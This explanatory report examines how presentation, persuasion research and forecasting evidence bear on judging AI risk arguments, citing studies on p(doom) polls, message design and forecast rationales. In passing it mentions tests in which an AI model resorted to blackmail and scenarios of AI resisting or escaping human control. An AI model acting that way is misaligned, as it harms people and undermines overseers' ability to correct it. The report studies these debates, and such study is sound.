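# How argumentative style affects the credibility of AI risk claims

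## What readers of an AI risk case have to judge

An AI risk case argues that future AI will, or will not, cause grave harm. It can be a book, a blog post, a resignation statement or testimony to legislators. Most of the present dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the view behind many alarming cases into three claims: that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. The alarm also depends on the claim that people will fail to control such systems.

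In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, replied the same week. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

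The writer Cal Newport made the reassuring case in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), which argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it may not be possible, and that making today's language models larger will not be nearly enough. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk." This reassurance is only about extinction, and Newport still calls the companies reckless and wants outside intervention.

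### Why nobody can score most of these claims yet

Hubinger puts the probability that humanity will be gone by 2036 at somewhat above 10%. Humanity's survival past that date would not refute the estimate, because events with that probability usually don't happen, and if humanity is gone, no one will be left to check it. Newport's claim has no date. Building superintelligence would refute it, but each year without superintelligence fits both Newport's view and that of an alarmed forecaster whose dates were a little early.

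The two sides also disagree about which present evidence counts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can test their safety ideas only before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, and that the ideas must work on the first try after that. On this view, good behavior by today's weaker systems is poor evidence about later ones. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is in practice unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. They also doubt that the two stages will be sharply divided, because they think AI systems will probably pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can learn from what goes wrong.

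Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from current systems, including tests in which a model resorted to blackmail. They read these incidents as signs of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues read them as distinctly human behavior, and so as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The record to date therefore does not settle the dispute. If the risk claim is unfalsifiable, it is hard to judge now, but it could still be true. If there really were only one try at building superintelligence safely, the world beforehand would look much as it does now.

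Reassuring cases can be just as hard to test. One of the best known is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they explain that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because it concerns how slowly society absorbs AI, whatever the pace of the technology. That position is coherent, but it means readers can't use the most visible kind of AI news to test it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the field lacks ways of resolving its predictions, and that people may not know whether someone has built "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans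 at everything) even after the fact.

Most cases include some claims that can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, and anyone can check that against results. It helps to examine such predictions separately from the rest of the case. For the large claim that remains, which events have not tested, readers have little to go on except the argument and the way its author presents it.

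### Credibility, persuasiveness and accuracy

Credibility is how believable an audience finds a claim or its author, whether or not the claim is true. Persuasiveness is how much a case changes what the audience believes. Accuracy is how well a claim or forecast matches what happens. A reader who already agreed with Newport may find the essay entirely credible without being persuaded by it, because their beliefs stay the same. Another reader may distrust an author and still be left worried by a vivid image.

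Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders sided with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The posts' reach shows how much attention they got, and Sanders's support shows that one powerful reader found them credible, but neither is evidence of whether the odds of extinction are one in ten or one in a million.

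How credible an argument seems depends partly on the reader, too. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments in which people's prior beliefs about political topics mattered more to their evaluations of arguments than the quality of the arguments did. AI risk may differ from those topics, though it is becoming more political as senators seek to legislate on it. A reader's sense that a case is well argued is therefore weak evidence by itself that it is, and weakest when the reader already agreed with its conclusion.

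### Diagnostic value

Readers want any feature of a case, such as a chart or a numerical range, to help them tell accurate cases from inaccurate ones. A feature's diagnostic value is the share of accurate cases that have it divided by the share of inaccurate cases that have it.

In an example with invented numbers, 60% of accurate AI risk cases contain a section that answers objections, and 40% of inaccurate ones do. The diagnostic value of such a section is then 60 divided by 40, or 1.5.

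| Invented example | Accurate cases | Inaccurate cases | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Cases that answer objections | 12 | 32 | 27% |
| Cases that do not | 8 | 48 | 14% |

So a reader who finds the section should raise their belief that the case is accurate from 20% to about 27%, and one who finds it missing should lower it to about 14%. In odds, 20% is 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.5 gives 0.375, and 0.375 divided by 1.375 is about 27%. If half of the accurate cases and half of the inaccurate ones had the section, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 20%, however impressive the section was.

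These shifts are small. Moving a reader from 20% to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 4. A feature with a ratio of 1.5 justifies a move from 20% to only about 27%, so a reader who goes to 50% after seeing it has moved 23 points too far, and the excess is due to style alone. Two such features would justify a move to 36% if they were independent, but one careful author may well produce both, in which case the second adds little evidence.

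Calculating a real ratio requires a large set of cases whose outcomes are known, and no such set exists for predictions of human extinction. The available ratios come from fields such as politics and economics, where the outcomes of forecasts are known, and readers have to judge how well those ratios apply to AI risk.

### Symmetric and asymmetric techniques

Some ways of persuading work equally well for true and false claims. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, called these symmetric weapons in a 2017 essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. His plainest example is violence, which works equally well whoever is right. Documentaries, rhetoric and emotional appeals are also symmetric. A health agency can film the story of a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film the story of a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. If both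 hire good filmmakers, both films will convince viewers. An asymmetric weapon works better for whoever is right. Alexander's candidate is reasoned debate, because the side with the truth can usually find better evidence.

In the terms used above, a symmetric technique has a diagnostic value of 1, and an asymmetric one has a value above 1. Alexander argues that, in the long run, a side that relies on symmetric techniques wins only when it happens to have the better storytellers.

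Both sides of the AI dispute use many analogies and stories. Yudkowsky and Soares devote one of their book's three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett and colleagues object to the book's parables, but make their own case with a coworker who might have poisoned the office cookies and a comparison of the book to theology. Newport uses the fairy tale in his title, a fleet of experimental self-driving cars let loose on the interstate, and labs that want to summon "a digital God." This doesn't count against any of these writers, because an analogy can make a sound argument easier to follow. But a writer who was wrong could have used the same images, so a reader should set them aside before judging the argument.

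The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Alexander claims an advantage for reasoned debate only in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and allows that such conditions may never occur. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019), Alexander worried that reasoning might sometimes favor the wrong side. Features of careful argument can also be imitated. Once authors learn that readers trust numerical ranges or answered objections, careless authors can add them with little effort, and the diagnostic value of these features falls toward 1. Features that are hard to produce without doing the analysis keep their value.

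### Why readers fall back on surface cues

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is the standard psychological account of how people respond to persuasive messages. "Elaboration" means thinking through a message's content. People with both the motivation and the ability to do this take the "central route". They examine the arguments, and any change of mind tends to last. People who lack either one take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation or how polished the message looks. Distraction also pushes people toward the peripheral route. It weakens the effect of strong arguments and can strengthen the effect of weak ones, because the audience has less attention left for finding flaws.

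An adviser reading an AI risk case usually has the motivation to assess it but is more likely to lack the expertise. A central dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics, for example, is whether AI training resembles biological evolution closely enough for lessons about one to apply to the other. Few policymakers can settle that quickly, so even a diligent reader ends up judging who sounds more trustworthy.

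In the model, the same feature can also affect readers in different ways. They may treat Hubinger's job as a cue and accept a claim simply because an expert made it. They may also treat his job as evidence, whose strength depends on the claim. Someone who leads alignment science at Anthropic is in an excellent position to know whether the company has a plan for aligning superintelligence, but has much less of an advantage in estimating the probability of extinction by 2036.

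The evidence for the elaboration likelihood model is decent in general but weaker in detail. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter that pooled 134 effects and broadly confirmed the central prediction. One well-known experiment tests the model's prediction that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments. When the Many Labs 3 project reran it with 2,365 people, strong arguments did better than weak ones, but argument quality explained only about 3% of the variation in people's judgments, and the extra sensitivity did not reliably appear, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*. Petty and two colleagues then revised the procedure and found the effect. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* repeated the revised version in nine locations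 with 1,219 people and found the effect again, at a much smaller size. Critics add that the model is flexible enough to be hard to falsify, and some think its two routes to persuasion are really one process. This section needs only the modest claim that people with less time or knowledge rely more on cues.

Readers can reasonably use a cue with a diagnostic value above 1, particularly if they cannot test the content. Problems arise when a cue has a value near 1 but strongly affects what readers believe.

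### Two ways to be wrong

A reader can err by believing a false alarm or by dismissing a true one. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the harm of believing a false alarm. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, they argue that drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. Williams points to the danger of dismissing a true alarm, because the superintelligence view, if true, may be the most important truth in human history.

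A precise chart or a confident tone can make a false alarm convincing. Readers may also dismiss a true warning because its story sounds outlandish or its author seems odd, or because they mistake the calm of a reassuring essay for evidence. Williams warns against this kind of dismissal, pointing out that some people who take superintelligence seriously are pioneers of the field or have impressive forecasting records.

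How much a small shift in belief matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ignoring a true alarm is nine times as harmful as acting on a false one. Acting is then the better choice whenever the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being true. A feature with a diagnostic value of 1.5 would move a reader from 20% to 27%, and that reader should act either way. The same feature would move a reader from 8% to about 11.5%, and that reader should now act. Near the threshold, even a cue that deserves no weight can change a reader's decision.

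Before opening a particular case, a reader benefits from knowing how much presentation changes beliefs about AI risk and which features of an argument go with accurate forecasts. The reader can then check the charts and forecasting models, the probabilities and hedged language, the treatment of objections, and any detailed scenario, such as *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates in which AI escapes human control. Finally, the reader has to allow for the habits and pressures that policymakers bring to all of these judgments.

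## How much presentation changes beliefs about AI risk

Persuasion researchers usually test presentation by writing two versions of a message that differ in one respect, such as whether it tells a story, and giving each to a different group. They have run hundreds of these experiments, mostly on everyday subjects such as exercise, cancer screening, voting and giving to charity. Experiments on AI risk are newer and much rarer, so the older work gives the best first estimate of the likely size of the effects.

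### Small averages, wide variation

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalyzed 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), each about one choice a writer might face. Together these cover 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. For each choice, they calculated an average correlation, r, which is 0 if the two versions of a message are equally persuasive and moves further from 0 as the difference between them grows. The median of the 30 averages was about 0.10.

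That difference is small, equivalent to a 3-point gap on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15. If someone picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the better version would be more convinced about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two versions were equally persuasive. The true averages may be even smaller, because researchers are less likely to report results that show little difference.

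Several of the 30 choices resemble things that authors of AI risk cases do:

| Choice | Average r | Range expected to hold 95% of new results |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning opposing arguments, or leaving them out | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Intense language, or mild | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Statistics, or a story, as evidence | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Text with visual material, or text alone | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
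| Narrative, or non-narrative | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Metaphor, or none | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| Describing a threat as more severe, or less | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Vivid, or plain | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong arguments, or weak | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More evidence, or less | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

A choice with a small average effect can still have a large effect in one case. The last column gives the prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study should fall. The more familiar confidence interval only describes how precisely researchers know the average. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval includes zero, so the version that usually does better may well do worse next time. Strong threat appeals, which try hard to frighten, have the widest interval. Their average is 0.10, but the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.55. On the IQ-style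 scale, the scarier version could be anywhere from about 13 points less persuasive than the milder one to about 20 points more.

The results mostly remain inconsistent even when researchers specify the audience and the circumstances. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at combinations of two such conditions, 211 of the 214 intervals still included zero. They acknowledge that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet. Stories persuade slightly better on average, but for now that is little help in judging whether the story in a particular AI risk case has swayed its readers.

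These figures measure the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message. If both versions are very convincing, the difference will be small, so the review does not show that messages fail to persuade. The review also gives no estimate of the effect of stating quantities, which matters a great deal in AI risk cases. O'Keefe and Hoeken required at least ten results per meta-analysis, and the one on quantities had fewer. An AI risk case may also combine a story, a chart and a frightening forecast, and O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on whether the effects of such features add up.

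### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied the same experimental method to writing about AI. They tested the effect of describing software as though it had human abilities, a habit that critics often blame for AI hype. They edited published explanatory articles about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same substance. One version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do," while the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them."

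Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, Hou and colleagues had 815 participants, of whom 718 read one of the edited packets. They measured 13 outcomes, including whether people expect to lose control of AI and whether they think AI is good for society. When they pooled the results for the two technologies, the data for 12 outcomes favored the hypothesis that both wordings affect readers similarly, and the data for the other outcome were inconclusive.

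The other 97 participants read a packet that the researchers named "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. They came away with a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence that their view of AI's effect on society changed was overwhelming, since the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. That ratio measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size, so the shift may have been modest. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the belief that an extinction argument most needs to change.

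Hou and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that this one habit of wording has little effect in one sitting. That is narrower than their suggestion that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. They did not edit the Doomsday articles, which differed from the other packets in both tone and content, so the experiment cannot show which one moved readers. The safety-testing result is also weaker than it looks because the questions before and after reading were different and always came in the same order.

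Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did roughly the reverse, keeping the style constant and changing the content. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, then showed each person five items about existential risk, five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or nothing. The three experiments, run in 2024, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who saw the existential-risk headlines rated AI's capacity to cause catastrophe higher than those who saw nothing, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. All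 groups still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

Experiments with chatbots also suggest that facts account for much of their persuasive effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened an AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs, and *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that answers with more facts and statistics changed beliefs more. This is only partly reassuring for someone judging a case, because an author can pick accurate facts that all support one side. The amount of evidence is one of the most reliable persuaders in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, and a long list of evidence can accompany a bad forecast as easily as a good one.

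### What a short argument does to p(doom)

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls that asked people for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. None of the AI experiments covered so far asked for this. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had written up arguments for AI risk and wanted to know which ones the American public found convincing. It polled about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Each person gave a p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a p(doom) again.

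In the first round, people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their p(doom), which puzzled the pollsters. The likely cause was the counterarguments listed beneath each argument. With the counterarguments shown, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If up and down were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 80 tries. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, the answers moved up overall. However, they did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so something else may have differed between the rounds.

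One reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply to see whether the upward movement came back. The table above shows that, on average, mentioning the other side neither helps nor hurts a message. But that average, from O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, combines messages that answer the objections with messages that only mention them.

Even without counterarguments, the upward effect was weak. In the main round, 20% of people raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. With 500 people, that is roughly 100 increases and 75 decreases. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

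The poll's results were noisy. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which the poll introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom), about where a control should be, but third from the top for being compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested, more charitably, that people may have rated it as a good argument about music. The ranking is also shaky because each argument had only about 45 readers and every average fell between 2 and 3.

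Participants' ratings of the arguments didn't reliably match the changes in their probabilities. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was but cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. Asking an audience whether a case was good therefore doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower probabilities before they had read anything, perhaps because buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. A change of format can therefore shift a poll's estimate of how much risk the public sees even if nobody's opinion about AI has changed, so advisers who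 use such a figure should ask how the pollster collected the answers.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised p(doom) most, followed by those about dangerous new agents. Expert opinion, which campaigners often cite, did worst, behind even the music argument. One reader of the post suggested that the expert figure may have reassured people. The argument said that experts give substantial credence, for example 5%, to human extinction, but the people in the poll had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%.

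AI Impacts calls the poll small and "scrappy" and says it did no careful error checking. The poll's ranking of the arguments deserves little weight. The average shift deserves somewhat more, because it is consistent with the small effects in the larger persuasion literature.

### An evening with one speaker

A longer and more personal case seems to change people's beliefs more. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience believed before and after.

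About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median p(doom) rose from 50% to 70%. Attendees chose among seven ranges, so this 20-point rise is a move of one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times.

The movement depended on how much people said they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
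|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more attendee had heard nothing about the topic. Newcomers also gained more confidence in their answers than any other group. The pattern makes sense because experts had presumably met the arguments before, but the bottom row covers only ten people, two of whom moved. If experts moved up at the same 22% rate as the group above them, a sample of ten would still include no upward moves about one time in twelve. Kestin and Soares call the expert result tentative. They also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

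The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and arrived with a median estimate of 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Part of that gap comes from the question, which told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. After hearing a speaker argue that the risk is high, attendees may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors and wants people to believe the conclusion that the audience moved toward. The paper discloses this and lists most of these weaknesses, and its numbers are precise enough to show that the average change was modest.

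The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of the speaker, the setting or answering the same question twice. No one tested a talk by a skeptic such as Narayanan either, which might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. The first well-argued case that policymakers new to the subject hear, from either side, will probably affect them more than later ones.

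People who know the subject well can be very hard to persuade, even with far more time. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about the distant future. If so, the stability of informed people's views is no better evidence of what is true than the shifts in newcomers' views.

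### Which risks people find compelling

An author also chooses which danger to lead with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which was the most and which the least compelling for prompting action, such as signing a petition. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

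Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. A message's theme mattered more than its tactic, such as an appeal to consensus or a personal story. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, weak intuition for exponential growth and lack of comparable personal experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

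The ranking should be read with caution because each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower a theme's score. This happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist did badly and the other two averaged zero. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

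Participants also had to choose between messages, so one came last even if every message on the screen was persuasive, and nobody reported what they believed before or after the test. The result therefore does not conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that existential-risk headlines raised belief in catastrophic risk, because people can become a little more worried about extinction and still prefer to sign a petition about jobs.

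Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who argue that people need to mobilize the public to demand AI regulation, and they look for the audiences who would be easiest to recruit. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose research has the same purpose. The team thinks the extinction risk stands up to logical analysis, but recommends talking about jobs and children because that may build support for rules that would also guard against catastrophe. An AI risk case that opens with layoffs may therefore come from someone who is mainly worried about something else, so readers have reason to ask which danger the proposed policy is meant to address.

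### Whether the changes were correct, and whether they lasted

All of these researchers measured what people believe or prefer, and none could check the beliefs against events. A Harvard attendee who went from 50% to 70% moved closer to the truth if the real risk is 90%, but further from it if the real risk is 10%. People whose p(doom) fell after they saw counterarguments could likewise have become more or less accurate. O'Keefe and Hoeken's 1,149 studies measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behavior, so they don't show whether people became more accurate either.

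The AI studies also measured only short-term effects. Kestin and Soares surveyed people just before and just after the event. Hou and colleagues and AI Impacts asked again soon after people finished reading, and Hoes and Gilardi measured responses to headlines people had just seen. None of them surveyed the same people again weeks or months later, so nobody knows how much of the change in belief lasted.

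If such changes fade quickly, a decision made the week after a gripping briefing may rest on a view the decision-maker will not hold by the end of the year. Repetition could instead strengthen the effect. Hou and colleagues point out that a wording effect too small to detect in one session might build up over months of news, and policymakers hear about AI often. Anyone can roughly test whether a case changes their own view, and whether the change lasts, by writing down a probability before reading it, right afterward, and again some weeks later, using the same answer format each time.

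## Which features of an argument go with accurate forecasts

Forecasting tournaments offer the best evidence on which features of an argument go with accuracy. Entrants estimate the probability of near-term events, many explain their reasoning in writing, and the organizers later score each forecast against the outcome. Researchers can compare the explanations behind accurate forecasts with those behind inaccurate ones. Much of the data comes from ACE, a tournament run from 2010 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its questions concerned world affairs, such as whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014.

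### Sixty patterns of reasoning

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, 2026) describes sixty patterns of reasoning, drawn from psychology and from the training given to tournament forecasters. "Statistical reasoning", for instance, means looking at past cases or data, perhaps to work out a base rate (how often events of this kind happen). "Simplification bias" means forcing a complex situation into a simple story. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then scored 55,463 explanations from ACE on each pattern, from 0 to 2, at a total cost of about $400.

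The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If an event happens, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 20% forecast scores 0.64, so lower is better. Because some questions are easier than others, they compared each forecast with the median of other people's latest forecasts on the same question. They also compared each forecaster's performance over a whole season with everyone else's.

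They then combined the pattern scores into one quality score, using part of the data to set the weights and the rest to test them. This score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season, where much of the luck averages out. The correlations for older text-analysis software, which mostly counts types of words, were only 0.06 and 0.39.

Here, an accurate forecast is one in the better half for accuracy, and a good explanation is one in the higher half for quality. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of accurate forecasts have good explanations, compared with 44% of inaccurate ones, so good explanations are about 1.3 times as common among accurate forecasts. For forecasters over a season, the shares are about 67% and 33%, a ratio of about 2. A single essay about AI is one explanation, so the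 ratio of 1.3 is the better guide. For someone who has read years of an author's forecasts, the ratio is closer to 2.

The patterns associated with error included relying on gut feeling, oversimplifying, citing only the evidence that fits, treating an outcome as nearly certain, and using vague generalities. Accurate forecasters tended to give verifiable facts, describe concretely how an event would come about, and consider how much time was left. At the forecaster level, 36 patterns clearly correlated with accuracy, 34 of them in the direction the researchers had expected.

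The pattern with the most positive weight was a match between the explanation and the number. Calling an outcome very unlikely and then giving it a 40% chance is a mismatch, and anyone can check a stated p(doom) for this. For single forecasts, the pattern with the most negative weight was extreme confidence, meaning a claim that something "will" or "will not" happen. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the flat statement that superintelligence is a fairy tale are both examples. Titles are partly marketing, so it is fairer to check whether the text makes equally certain claims.

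Causal reasoning, which means naming the forces that will drive an outcome, appeared in 77% of explanations, while statistical reasoning appeared in 19%. Causal reasoning had a slightly negative weight in the quality score, which accounted for the other patterns. Most AI risk cases, alarming and reassuring alike, consist largely of causal reasoning, so readers can infer very little from its presence. The researchers had to drop ten patterns because fewer than 1% of explanations contained them. These included breaking a problem into parts and estimating each one, testing how much a result depends on its assumptions, and weighing the credibility of a source. Long reports on AI often do these things, but ACE provides no evidence on whether they go with accurate forecasts.

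Low quality scores predicted bad forecasts much better than high scores predicted the best ones. Forecasts in the lowest ninth of quality scores did worse than the crowd by 0.13 Brier points on average. The gap was 0.04 in the third ninth and changed little after that. Readers therefore have some justification for putting less trust in a case that is vague, one-sided and certain, but much less reason to prefer an excellent explanation to a decent one.

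### Comparison classes and conflicting considerations

Earlier research had concentrated on two habits of good forecasters. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) studied comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases, and dialectical complexity, which is how far a writer grapples with conflicting considerations. It illustrates comparison classes with a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range that summer. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which gives readers a rough idea of how often such launches happen.

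The preprint *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* reports that, among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with the use of comparison classes and 0.20 with dialectical complexity. Across 1,948 yearly records from ACE, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. Giving many reasons that all point the same way correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.11 among the online workers, about the same as the number of words.

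A list of comparison cases and their outcomes deserves more weight than an author's assurance that a forecast "takes the outside view." In one season, ACE forecasters ticked a box if they thought they had used a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for a measure that Karvetski and colleagues took from what the forecasters wrote.

Dialectical complexity is a less certain cue than these figures suggest. The software that measures it responds partly to words such as "however", which a writer can use without weighing anything. When Karvetski and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o look for dialectical complexity instead, the feature received no weight in either version of the quality score. It therefore seems to add little once a reader has taken the other patterns into account.

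In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied features such as uncertainty, readability and emotion in forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and in earnings forecasts by financial analysts. A model using only the language of the forecasts could predict which forecasters were skilled. On Good Judgment Open, better forecasters sounded more tentative, wrote more about the past than the future, and quoted outside sources more often.

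Some of these habits did not consistently go with accuracy when Karvetski and Meinel's team looked for them in the IARPA data. Tentative words went with accuracy among the online workers (0.17) but not in ACE (0.03), while quotations went with accuracy in ACE but not among the workers. Only attention to the past went with accuracy in both. A reader of AI risk cases should put little weight on any single habit, since most of these did not carry over even from one geopolitical tournament to another.

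### What human readers reward

Most policymakers will judge an explanation by reading it rather than scoring it on sixty patterns. In ACE's last season, forecasters read explanations, without the probabilities, for questions they had already answered. They rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 5, following a checklist of good forecasting practice. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) analyzed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations. The average rating correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the quality score on the same explanations.

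The readers mostly favored features that went with accurate forecasts, but they gave some features too much weight and others too little. They rewarded verifiable facts and marked down vague generalities. They also rated longer explanations higher (a correlation of 0.62), although length had almost no relation to accuracy. Extreme confidence was the feature most strongly linked to inaccurate forecasts, but it hardly affected their ratings. Within the top two-thirds of ratings, a higher rating was almost no help in predicting which forecast would be more accurate. Two readers who sorted explanations into above-average and the rest agreed 69% of the time, only slightly more often than by chance.

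Ratings predicted accuracy better in a more recent Forecasting Research Institute experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025. Across 42,809 explanations, readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly above the 0.16 for a quality score with weights from ACE. Readers rated how much an explanation had helped them update their own forecast. That may be a better basis for ratings than whether the author followed a checklist, though the two studies differed in many other ways. Length was again the best predictor of the ratings.

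The table converts the main correlations into approximate diagnostic values, using the same method as before.

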